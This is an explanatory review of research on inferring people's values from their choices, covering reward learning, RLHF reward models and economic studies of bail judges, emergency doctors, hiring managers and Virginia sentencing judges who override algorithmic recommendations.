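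A sensible explanation might be that the judge cares about children and about court appearances, but underestimates the risk posed by people who seem settled. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an explanation takes a longer program because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those choices would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

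They don't prove this part of the argument. They point out that a formal definition of a sensible explanation would probably already solve the problem. Their evidence is that people disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

Even if the sensible explanation were among the simplest, an opposite explanation would be about equally simple. It reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner pursue the opposite of whatever rewards it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the behavior stays the same. For example, a judge who wants defendants to come to court and is fairly good at getting them there would act exactly like one who wants them to miss court and is equally bad at making that happen. An AI that adopted the opposite explanation would work against everything the judge wants.

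One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be the single character "0". The argument therefore covers only languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered penalizing programs that take a long time to run, and found that absurd explanations would still be among the simplest.

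### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how well they plan. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards.

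If she wants money and is calculating the odds, she should call, because Bob is unlikely to hold both tens. If she instead wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, she should also call. Her values in the two cases are opposites, but her beliefs differ too, so the action is the same.

We could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but this would help only if we assume that she can pursue her goal competently when she knows them. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code, as long as we could trust that a variable called "cards" really represented cards, but a human brain has no such labels.

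Rambachan makes assumptions of this kind about judges. He assumes that judges consider both missed court dates and needless jailing bad, which rules out the mirror image. Few people would object to that. To infer his range of weights, he also assumes that the judge's beliefs are accurate. This is much more doubtful, because the accuracy of those beliefs is usually what we are trying to find out.

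### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn a person's biases and values together. They used simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others gave too much weight to immediate rewards, looked only a few steps ahead, or were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a version that sometimes chose worse actions at random.

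The researchers assumed that an agent plans the same way on every grid. They then tried adding one of two assumptions, either that the rewards are known on some grids or that the agent is close to rational. In the second case, they first trained the program to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust to the agent's behavior. To score each method, they had a perfect planner use the inferred reward function and measured what share of the maximum reward it could collect.

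| What the program assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The agent usually chooses better actions, with random errors | 79.7% |
| Biases learned from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Biases learned from a near-rational starting point | 86.4% |
| Biases learned with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When the agent was a perfect planner, the program with neither assumption predicted its moves on new grids with 72 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for the program that started from near-rationality. Yet the more accurate program inferred a reward function that was almost worthless. A model can therefore predict people's choices well without identifying what they want.

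Learning biases also had a drawback, because the program used a neural network that could only approximate good planning. An exact planner that assumed rationality recovered 97.5 percent of the reward from overconfident agents, while the two learning methods recovered 82.1 and 86.7 percent. But the exact planner recovered only 8.7 percent from agents that were rational apart from random errors, while the learning methods recovered over 91 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, programs should combine learning with what psychologists already know about human biases. They tested only simulated agents and acknowledge that real people may have different biases in different tasks.

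*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also proposes using tasks with known rewards, in this case to learn how to infer rewards directly from behavior, without modeling the biases in between. Such tasks are easiest to find where everyone agrees on the goal. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game. The researchers could then infer what servers believed about their chances when they aimed in different directions. We can't assume we know a bail judge's goal.

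Laidlaw and Russell instead assume a particular kind of mistake. For example, an emergency doctor might decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate, ignoring the electrocardiogram. To a researcher with the full file, the doctor seems to treat some low-risk patients and send some high-risk ones home. But if the researcher groups patients by blood pressure and heart rate alone, they will find that the doctor treats every group whose average risk is above, say, 25 percent. That cutoff reveals how the doctor weighs needless treatment against a missed heart attack, even though many of the decisions are mistaken.

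If the researcher doesn't know which facts the doctor ignores, they may still be able to infer both those facts and the weight. This requires many more decisions, and a further technical condition must hold. To halve the margin of error, the researcher needs roughly four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

The approach works only if the doctor makes the best possible use of the facts they consider. A judge who wrongly concludes that a defendant is safe because the defendant has children doesn't meet this condition. Laidlaw and Russell show that if we assume only that someone's decisions are nearly as good as possible, even unlimited data may not reveal the weight.

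### What an aid program's rankings imply

Governments also make choices from which researchers can try to infer values. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, studied PROGRESA, a Mexican program that paid cash to poor families on condition that they visited doctors or sent their children to school. They published a revised version in 2025 as *What Do Policies Value?*

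A program may give a family priority because the family will benefit more or because officials care more about families like it. To tell these reasons apart, we need to know how much each family benefits. If officials are indifferent between helping a family that would gain 2 units and a family of another kind that would gain 1.8, they must be giving each unit of the first family's gain 0.9 times the weight of the second's.

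This calculation was possible because PROGRESA's administrators had randomly chosen which villages would join first. Of 506 villages, 320 joined in 1998 and 186 in 2000. Björkegren and colleagues used data on 6,642 households with children to estimate how much each kind of household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. They then looked for the weights that best explained how the program had ranked households.

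The program gave indigenous households 47 percent higher priority than otherwise similar households, but its ranking was consistent with giving them 11.7 percent *less* weight than other households, because they gained much more from the money. The researchers estimate that if the program had weighted all households equally, it would have given indigenous households about four times the priority of others.

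Officials built the ranking to identify families with low incomes, not those who would benefit most, and they may not have known how much indigenous households would gain. If they didn't know, the lower weight reflects missing information rather than lower regard for indigenous people. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken beliefs could produce such a result. They describe the weights as values "consistent with" the policy, and suggest that officials who dislike those values can change the ranking.

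The estimates for health are even harder to interpret as officials' values. The ranking was consistent with valuing a prevented day of child sickness at no more than 2 percent of a day's consumption, and the best single estimate was negative. Mexican residents surveyed by the researchers in 2021 valued it at 34 percent. The officials probably cared about sick children but did not consider health effects when they drew up a ranking based on poverty.

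The method is also limited to the outcomes that researchers include. For example, if officials wanted to protect families from debt but researchers left debt out, the researchers would attribute the officials' choices to something else.

### Raters who consider things the model has no data on

Companies that train AI chatbots infer values from choices on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people are shown pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer in each pair. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

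In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out that this method assumes the reward model has access to everything the raters considered. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the model's data. One rater may be looking for helpful answers and another for harmless ones, but the data include only which answer each preferred. The "predicted judge" in the New York bail study had the same limitation because it had no data on defendants' children.

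With hidden context, the reward model blends the raters' different standards into one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks answers as the Borda count does, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while the other 45 prefer B to C and C to A. Answer A wins 55 percent of its comparisons. Answer B wins 45 percent of those with A and all of those with C, an average of 72.5 percent. The reward model therefore scores B higher, although most raters prefer A.

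Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. A wide range can mean that raters are applying different standards. Developers can then train the chatbot to avoid answers that some raters would score very badly, even if the average is high. The researchers also connect hidden context to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give answers its developers meant to prevent.

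Later work shows that comparisons alone don't reveal such a range. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the scores for each answer as a bell curve. If we double every average score and the spread, the model predicts the same comparisons. The paper proposes adding two questions about each answer on its own, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Suppose "acceptable" means a score above 0 and "excellent" a score above 1. If 84 percent of responses call an answer acceptable and 50 percent call it excellent, the average must be about 1 and the standard deviation about 1. This works as long as the scores follow a bell curve and the thresholds are right.

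*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies a model that learns how far to trust each rater, including raters who consistently choose the worse answer. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image, the model fits the same comparisons equally well if we reverse all the rewards and treat every reliable rater as perverse. In practice, which version the model learns depends on where training starts and on whether most raters are reliable. The assumption that most people know what they are doing decides between the two versions, much as the near-rational starting point did for Shah and colleagues.

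Other researchers try to correct for raters' biases directly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to comparisons that a cognitive bias has probably distorted. This requires deciding in advance where biases are likely, and a comparison with less weight still counts toward the answer that the bias favored. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether an observer can identify a user's bias from behavior, and argues for intervening instead of only watching.

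### Choices and considered values

Even if we could separate people's values from their beliefs about risk, their choices might not reflect what they would want after thinking it over. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how large this gap could be. In its model, the odds that someone picks answer *i* over answer *j* depend on three things:

log-odds = attention × (*v*<sub>*i*</sub> − *v*<sub>*j*</sub>) + default.

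Here *v* is how good the person would judge an answer to be on careful reflection. The default is a pull toward one answer regardless of its quality, perhaps because that answer comes first.

Suppose raters pick the first of two answers 73 percent of the time, which is a log-odds of about 1. They may be paying full attention and consider the first answer better by 1 point, with no default pull. Or they may consider the second answer better by 1 point but pay only half attention and feel a default pull of 1.5 toward the first, since 0.5 × (−1) + 1.5 = 1. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same choices even though the raters' considered judgments are opposite.

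In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, the economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that explain people's choices from those that represent their actual interests. They expect the two to differ most when people choose passively, face complicated options, have little experience, are targeted by marketing or must weigh the present against the future. For example, workers are much more likely to save for retirement when their employer enrolls them automatically than when they have to sign up for the same plan, so it is hard to tell from their choices how much they want to save.

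A bail hearing has some of these features. The judges in New York received a release recommendation for each defendant, and following it was the easy choice. The records would look the same whether a judge followed it because they agreed or because they didn't have time to think.

In a starker example from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, step into the road and are hit by a car coming from the right. Nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose setting aside choices people made while misunderstanding their options. Among the remaining choices, they count one option as better than a second only if the person never picks the second when both are available.

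This approach avoids reading too much into inconsistent behavior, but it often leaves options unranked. If a judge releases a carer on Monday and jails a similar one on Friday, we can't tell from these decisions how much the judge values a carer's freedom. We could disregard the Friday decision because the judge was tired, but we would then need evidence that tiredness explains it, rather than some difference between the two carers.

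## When the aim is agreed, do people who override the algorithm do better?

To infer people's values from their choices, researchers have to assume that those people judge the risks correctly. When law or practice gives a decision one main aim, researchers can instead take that aim as given and test people's judgment. They check whether overrides, the human decisions that depart from an algorithm's recommendation, achieve the aim better than following the recommendation would have. Overrides should improve outcomes if they rest on useful private information, and worsen them if they rest on misjudgments. Economists have made such comparisons for bail judges, emergency doctors and hiring managers.

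### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there lets judges consider a defendant's circumstances only if they bear on the risk of pretrial misconduct (missing court or being arrested again). The researchers note that their method would be hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims.

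Judges there receive a report that scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommends jail for the defendants with the top score for a new arrest, about 16 percent of the total. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to jail and 12 percent of the recommendations to release. Of the people they released against the algorithm's advice, 29 percent missed court or were arrested again, compared with 14 percent of those they released in line with it.

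A judge may override the algorithm out of a wish to release more people, so this difference doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes. Angelova and colleagues therefore held the release rate fixed, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done, and compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A judge can do better only by releasing safer people than the algorithm would.

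The algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Judges working the same shifts see similar defendants, because the court assigns cases quasi-randomly. Suppose some judges release 80 percent of defendants below a certain score, and 10 percent of those released commit misconduct. Other judges release 90 percent, and 11 percent of those released commit misconduct. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 12 percent, which is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below that score. The researchers rarely had to extend the trend far, because many judges already release nearly all low-scoring defendants.

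After allowing for chance, the researchers estimate that 90 percent of judges do worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' departures from its ranking raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

The researchers also estimate that 69 percent of judges do worse than they would by releasing people at random, but this result is much less certain. The misconduct rate was 15.9 percent among the people judges released, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7 percent if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of the people they jailed would have committed misconduct if released. Yet the algorithm had recommended jail for 42 percent of the people judges jailed and only 10 percent of the people they released. The 14.7 percent estimate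 has a standard error of 1 point, so the true rate for the jailed group could be as high as 20 percent. Without the researchers' adjustment for shift and time, the share of judges doing worse than random release fell to 41 percent, while the share doing worse than the algorithm rose to 97 percent.

### What set the better judges apart

The estimates for individual judges are too uncertain to show which ones make up the 10 percent who beat the algorithm, so the researchers formed a "high-skill" group of judges with more than a 10 percent chance of doing so. This group probably includes some who don't. At the same release rate, its misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the other judges' was 3.5 points higher. Luck may account for some of the gap, because the researchers sorted judges by the same results they then compared. But judges' performance in the first half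 of their cases helped predict their performance in the second half.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and did not clearly differ in experience, sex, race, party or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. But the researchers tested eight characteristics, so one result like this could easily arise by chance.

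The groups did differ in how they used private information. As in the New York bail study, the researchers built a "predicted judge" for each group from the recorded characteristics the algorithm uses. The two performed almost identically. The high-skill judges did better than their predicted judge, so whatever else they considered helped them, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

Researchers usually cannot see private information, but here they could see much of it. The judges generally decided from the written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report included details that the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness and warnings from a pretrial officer. Low-skill judges were especially reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone, though neither was a strong sign of risk. They were also less cautious than high-skill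 judges about defendants whose reports contained warnings, even though those warnings predicted misconduct.

Low-skill judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant before them. After they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' rate hardly changed, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Across all judges, the additional people jailed were mostly low-risk, and the misconduct rate among those released barely fell.

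A judge who feared public blame might become stricter for four shifts, but a settled concern for defendants' children would give a judge no reason to. The stricter decisions would then reflect a different aim rather than a mistaken forecast. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps by reducing the blame if the defendant reoffends.

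The high-skill judges may have had another advantage besides better prediction. They were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If these measures prevent misconduct, some of the judges' success came from the conditions they set rather than their choice of whom to release.

### Could the other judges have had different aims?

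A judge might tolerate missed hearings in order to prevent violence. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with different definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted each offense by its estimated cost to society.

| What counts as misconduct | Judges who do worse than the algorithm | Judges who do worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date or new arrest | 90% | 69% |
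| Missed court date only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrest only | 89% | 84% |
| New arrest for a violent crime only | 94% | 92% |
| All misconduct, weighted by social cost | 91% | 80% |

Most judges did worse than the algorithm on every measure, so a greater concern about violence doesn't explain their results. A concern for racial equality doesn't explain them either. The researchers compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, and found that about two-thirds of judges produced a larger gap than the algorithm would have. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller gaps.

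The researchers then compared judges and the algorithm within groups defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge. If judges had done worse because they were deliberately lenient toward young people, for example, they should have done no worse than the algorithm when the comparison included only young people. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

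These tests don't cover harm to a defendant's family, but we can estimate how much weight it would need to offset the misconduct added by the overrides, as we did for New York. Among all defendants, the overrides led to about 2 more cases of misconduct per 100 (2.4 × 0.83). Based on the number of overrides in each direction, an algorithm with the same overall release rate would have jailed 8 to 10 people per 100 whom the judges freed, and freed the same number whom the judges jailed. To break even, the judges' choice in each of these exchanges would need an unrecorded benefit worth 0.20 to 0.24 of a missed court date or new arrest. If only one exchange in five kept a carer out of jail, that benefit would have to be worth at least one missed court date or new arrest.

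Many of these exchanges may not have been deliberate. In 82 percent of the releases that went against a recommendation to jail, the judge had set money bail and the defendant had paid it. Some of those judges may have expected the defendant to stay in jail. If so, they misjudged the defendant's finances, which the report did not cover, rather than the risk of misconduct. Low-skill judges set money bail more often than high-skill judges, and did particularly badly when they set it.

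### Who gets tested for a heart attack

An emergency doctor who suspects a heart attack has to decide whether to test for a blocked artery. One test monitors the heart during exercise. In another, called catheterization, a cardiologist threads an instrument into the heart's arteries and looks for a blockage on an x-ray. Testing is expensive and catheterization can cause a stroke or kidney failure, but a missed blockage can kill the patient. The main aim of testing is to find patients who would benefit from treatment, usually a stent (a small tube that reopens the artery).

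In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. The doctors had no algorithm to override. The researchers trained one afterward on 16,405 facts available at the start of a visit, then looked at cases where the doctors' decisions departed from its predictions.

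Doctors had tested many patients who were very unlikely to have a blockage. In the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients, testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved, compared with $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. 62 percent of tests went to patients for whom testing cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for whether care is worth its price.

Doctors had also left many high-risk patients untested. They tested only 38 percent of the patients whose predicted risk was as high as that of the riskiest fifth of tested patients. Among untested patients in the top two of ten risk levels, 8.3 percent had a major cardiac event within 30 days, such as death, a dangerous heart rhythm or a late diagnosis of heart damage. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1 percent, and guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk is above 2 percent.

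Bad incentives alone can't easily explain both errors. A doctor paid for each test has a reason to test low-risk patients but no reason to skip high-risk ones. A doctor who makes both errors is ranking patients badly, much like the judges who failed Rambachan's test.

### Did the doctors have good unrecorded reasons?

Doctors had valuable private information about risk. If the algorithm's predictions for untested high-risk patients had been right, testing them would have found about ten times as many blockages as doctors had found, which is implausible. For patients with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, the researchers could add some of what the doctor had seen to the algorithm's inputs. This lowered the predicted risk of every one of the riskiest untested patients. The researchers therefore relied on what later happened to untested patients rather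 than on the predictions.

Doctors might also have recognized the danger but thought the patient too frail for treatment. The researchers had already excluded people aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer. The remaining high-risk untested patients were 58.5 years old on average, close to the tested patients' 57.8. Patients with a recorded reason to avoid treatment were about ten years older.

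As a further check, the researchers looked at high-risk patients who had received neither a test for blockage nor an ECG. An ECG is cheap and painless, and a doctor who suspects a blockage will order one even for a patient too frail for a stent, because the result guides medication and monitoring. Of these patients, 4.3 percent had a major cardiac event within 30 days. That was lower than the 7.5 percent for all untested patients in the same risk group, so doctors' reasons explain some of the missing tests, but it was still more than twice the guideline threshold. The rate was 6.6 percent among high-risk untested patients who had not been given a common blood test for heart damage.

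The researchers also compared shifts, because patients seen by some triage teams were more likely to be tested. Testing more patients made no detectable difference to health on average. But among the highest-risk fifth of patients, those who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points.

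It is hard to believe that testing alone had such a large effect. On a Monday evening, for example, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9 percent of the riskiest patients and the lowest-testing shifts tested 16.8 percent. If testing alone explained the difference in deaths, those three extra tests per 100 patients would have prevented two or three deaths. The researchers also estimate the difference in testing at 26.5 percentage points, which would mean about one death prevented for every ten additional tests. Teams that test more may also give high-risk patients better care in other ways. The 30-day results for patients without an ECG don't depend on this comparison.

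The researchers suggest that doctors pay attention to too few facts and give too much weight to textbook symptoms. The model that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the best model of the same type for predicting who had a blockage used 224. Doctors were also 16 percentage points more likely to test patients with chest pain than others with the same predicted risk.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

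In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The researchers can't name the job, but compare it to data entry or call-center work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. The measured target was how long workers stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, although the firms paid for training that often took several weeks.

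After firms introduced the test, the people they hired stayed about 25 percent longer. Managers sometimes made "exceptions," such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. On average, they made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 percent less time. This held among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If the exceptions had rested on good private information, managers who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer.

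The researchers had no data on job offers, so some hires they counted as exceptions may not have been. A manager who hires a yellow applicant because every green one has turned the job down hasn't overruled the test. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. They also followed applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Compared with reds hired ahead of them from the same pool, passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer and passed-over yellows about 12 percent longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4 percent longer than yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

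A manager might accept a shorter stay in return for a more productive worker. The researchers had data on output per hour, such as the number of calls a worker handled, for about a quarter of the people hired. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. The best estimate was slightly negative, and the data rule out anything more than a tiny improvement. Workers who stayed longer also tended to produce more per hour, so there was little sign of a trade-off between length of stay and productivity.

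### Private information, different aims or mistakes?

All three studies give good evidence that the typical override didn't improve the measured outcome, despite any private information people had. The heart study's evidence is the most direct because the researchers could see what happened to the patients doctors didn't test. Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and Hoffman and colleagues could follow only the rejected applicants who were hired later.

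Overriding can still be the right choice. A tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm. An earlier draft by Angelova and colleagues cites a study in which child-maltreatment hotline workers were more likely to override a recommendation when the software had miscalculated it. Angelova and colleagues also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients. Doctors presumably want the best for their own families, so some of these departures may reflect knowledge missing from the guidelines.

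The studies differ more in how well they rule out other aims. The heart study makes the strongest case for error, but mainly for the patients whom doctors failed to test. Doctors may over-test to reassure patients or avoid lawsuits. Some high-risk patients may have refused an invasive test, but that wouldn't explain why they had no ECG. Fear of blame is a more troublesome possibility. Doctors may expect more blame for missing a heart attack in someone with chest pain than in someone with nausea. They might then test too many of the first group and too few of the second, even if they judged every risk correctly. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's argument about incentives doesn't cover this, because they assume that a doctor gains equally from testing any patient. But fear of blame would be a poor reason to leave a high-risk patient untested.

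For bail, the evidence that judges err is fairly strong, but it could still be overturned if concern for defendants' children explains their decisions. However, judges who decide from a short report may seldom know enough about a defendant's family to act on that concern. The details the researchers took from the reports include addresses and telephone numbers, but nothing about children.

The hiring study provides the least evidence about whether people were mistaken or had other aims. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, "bias" covers both a manager who misreads an interview and one who knowingly prefers applicants with shared interests. Either would lead to more exceptions and shorter stays. Managers might also have chosen people who were more accurate or more polite to customers, which output per hour doesn't measure. The median stay was 99 days, so a 6 percent reduction is only about six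 days, and a modest improvement in the quality of the work could make up for it. A manager may also have wanted to give a job to someone who badly needed one, an aim the firm may not share.

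## What does it look like when people do pursue other aims?

Angelova and colleagues could judge overrides by the one main aim that bail law sets. Judges passing sentence have several aims, including punishment, mercy and preventing crime, and child-protection workers have more to consider than the outcome the software predicts. Researchers have found people in both jobs departing from an algorithm in consistent ways that suggest a different aim.

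### Virginia's risk score for sentencing

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and increased sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, the state also aimed to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and a new sentencing commission developed a risk score to identify the safest. Courts across the state began using the score in July 2002. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies its effects.

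The score covers people convicted of drug offenses, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's guidelines recommend jail or prison. It predicts whether they will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for age, sex, employment, marital status, the offense and the criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, four more than having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult.

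Judges see little of this arithmetic. The cover sheet shows the recommended sentencing range and, below it, a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment." A tick means that the defendant scored below a cutoff, which the commission first set to include the lowest-risk quarter of defendants. Defendants with a tick are recommended for diversion, which means probation or a similar penalty instead of jail, or a shorter jail term instead of prison. The score is on a later page, but it only ranks defendants and gives no probability of reoffending.

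Judges are free to ignore the recommendation. Most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, often after a deal with the prosecutor, so the sentences reflect prosecutors' choices as well as judges'.

### How sentences changed

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just above and just below the cutoff, who had similar ages, records and recommended sentences. Those just below it, who were recommended for diversion, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Far from the cutoff, the score raised sentences by about 10 percent for the fifth of defendants with the highest estimated scores and lowered them by about 7 percent for the fifth with the lowest. But judges granted diversion to only 44 percent of those recommended for it.

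The researchers measured the overall effect by comparing eligible cases before and after July 2002, using cases without a score to account for other changes over the same period. Neither the share of eligible defendants sent to jail or prison nor the average sentence changed. The tool could only recommend leniency, so judges must have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher. In effect, they sent fewer people with low scores to prison and more people with high scores.

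That exchange should have reduced crime, but the main estimate shows new felony convictions within three years rising by about one percentage point. The researchers tried 15 combinations of samples, time periods and definitions of reoffending, and few showed a clear change in either direction. The most favorable suggest fewer new felony charges after five or seven years, but sentences in that sample may also have become about 4 percent longer, so the extra time behind bars could explain the fall. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version, reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

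### Leniency toward the young

Part of the explanation may be that judges were reluctant to lock up young people. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to get diversion. This was true of people with and without the tick. Only 16 percent of those without the tick got diversion, so 6 or 7 points is a large difference.

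The researchers then simulated strict adherence to the score, with everyone below the cutoff avoiding jail and prison. Everyone above it gets the sentence judges typically gave people with the same score and recommended sentence, regardless of age.

Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants and made their sentences about 12 percent longer. Strict adherence to the score would have raised their chance by 15 points and lengthened their sentences by about half (the working paper gives both 45 and 53 percent). According to the published version, strict adherence would also have reduced overall incarceration, which was one of the state's goals, but at the expense of young defendants.

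Stevenson and Doleac considered two other reasons why crime did not fall. They found evidence against the first, that prison might make people more likely to offend afterward and so cancel the benefit of locking up riskier people. Defendants just above the cutoff, who got harsher sentences, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, and 6 points less likely within seven.

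The other possibility, that the score predicts badly, has more support. Neither Virginia's score nor the researchers' own machine-learning model explained more than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended. Both could still separate the extremes. Among defendants who received no jail or prison time, the tenth rated riskiest reoffended at a rate about 14 percentage points higher than the tenth rated safest.

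The researchers did not estimate how much crime strict adherence would have prevented, because that would require guessing what people in prison would have done if free. Leniency toward the young is a plausible reason for the missing gains, but nobody knows how much of the shortfall it explains.

### Why youth raises risk but lowers blame

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin describe a conflict that judges face when sentencing young people. Young people are more likely to reoffend, which is a reason for a longer sentence if the purpose is to prevent crime. But courts have often considered them less blameworthy because they are immature and impulsive, so a judge who wants to punish people as they deserve has reason to give a shorter sentence. When both purposes count, lower blame should offset some or all of the effect of higher risk.

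An algorithm that predicts reoffending takes account of youth as a risk factor but not as a reason for leniency. More accurate predictions could therefore make it harsher toward the people it is worst to lock up, as with the carers in the imaginary court.

The 14-point difference between the riskiest and safest tenths gives a rough idea of how much blame would have to matter. Suppose a judge has one prison place and gives it to an older man from the safest tenth instead of a 20-year-old from the riskiest tenth. Over three years, this adds at most about 0.14 expected felony reconvictions. The judge's choice is still better if the older man's greater blame matters at least as much as that increase. For two defendants whose risks are closer, a smaller difference in blame would be enough.

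A judge can weigh the two sides of youth only if they know how much of the score comes from age. Stevenson and Slobogin studied the violence score produced by COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool, and found that age alone could explain almost 60 percent of the variation in it, substantially more than criminal history, sex or race could. A judge who sees only the label "high risk" may take it as a sign of bad character when it mostly reflects the defendant's youth. Stevenson and Slobogin therefore want such tools to show which factors contributed most to a score.

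When judges pursue other aims, following the algorithm can be a mistake by their own standards. A judge who believes in leniency for young people but doesn't know that the algorithm's score counts youth heavily against them may give them longer sentences than the judge thinks right.

### Mercy or a mistake about risk?

Stevenson and Doleac think it unlikely that judges who spare young defendants are simply misjudging the risk, and they point to a long tradition of leniency toward the young. Every state has a separate justice system for people below a certain age, usually 18, and some states also have gentler rules for adults under 21 or 25. When they were writing, Vermont had decided to raise the age for its juvenile courts to 20.

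The tradition makes mercy a likely motive, but a judge with no special regard for youth could produce the same figures. Suppose two defendants each score 20 points. A 20-year-old has 13 points for age and 7 for everything else, while a 45-year-old has 20 points for a long criminal record. A judge who pays attention to records and doesn't realize how strongly age predicts reoffending will think the 20-year-old is much safer, and so be more lenient. That leniency comes from a prediction mistake, but the researchers would count it as leniency toward the young because they compared people with the same total score.

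They also matched defendants on the sentence the guidelines recommend. That sentence depends partly on the criminal record, so the matching makes this explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule it out.

The researchers also used their own machine-learning model to test whether judges departed from the score because they could assess risk better. If judges had been sparing defendants who were safer than Virginia's score implied, those defendants should have had lower predicted risk in the second model too, but the researchers found no sign of this. This is evidence against the idea that judges were correcting the score's errors, at least using facts in the records. It doesn't show whether judges were being merciful or wrongly believed that young people are safe.

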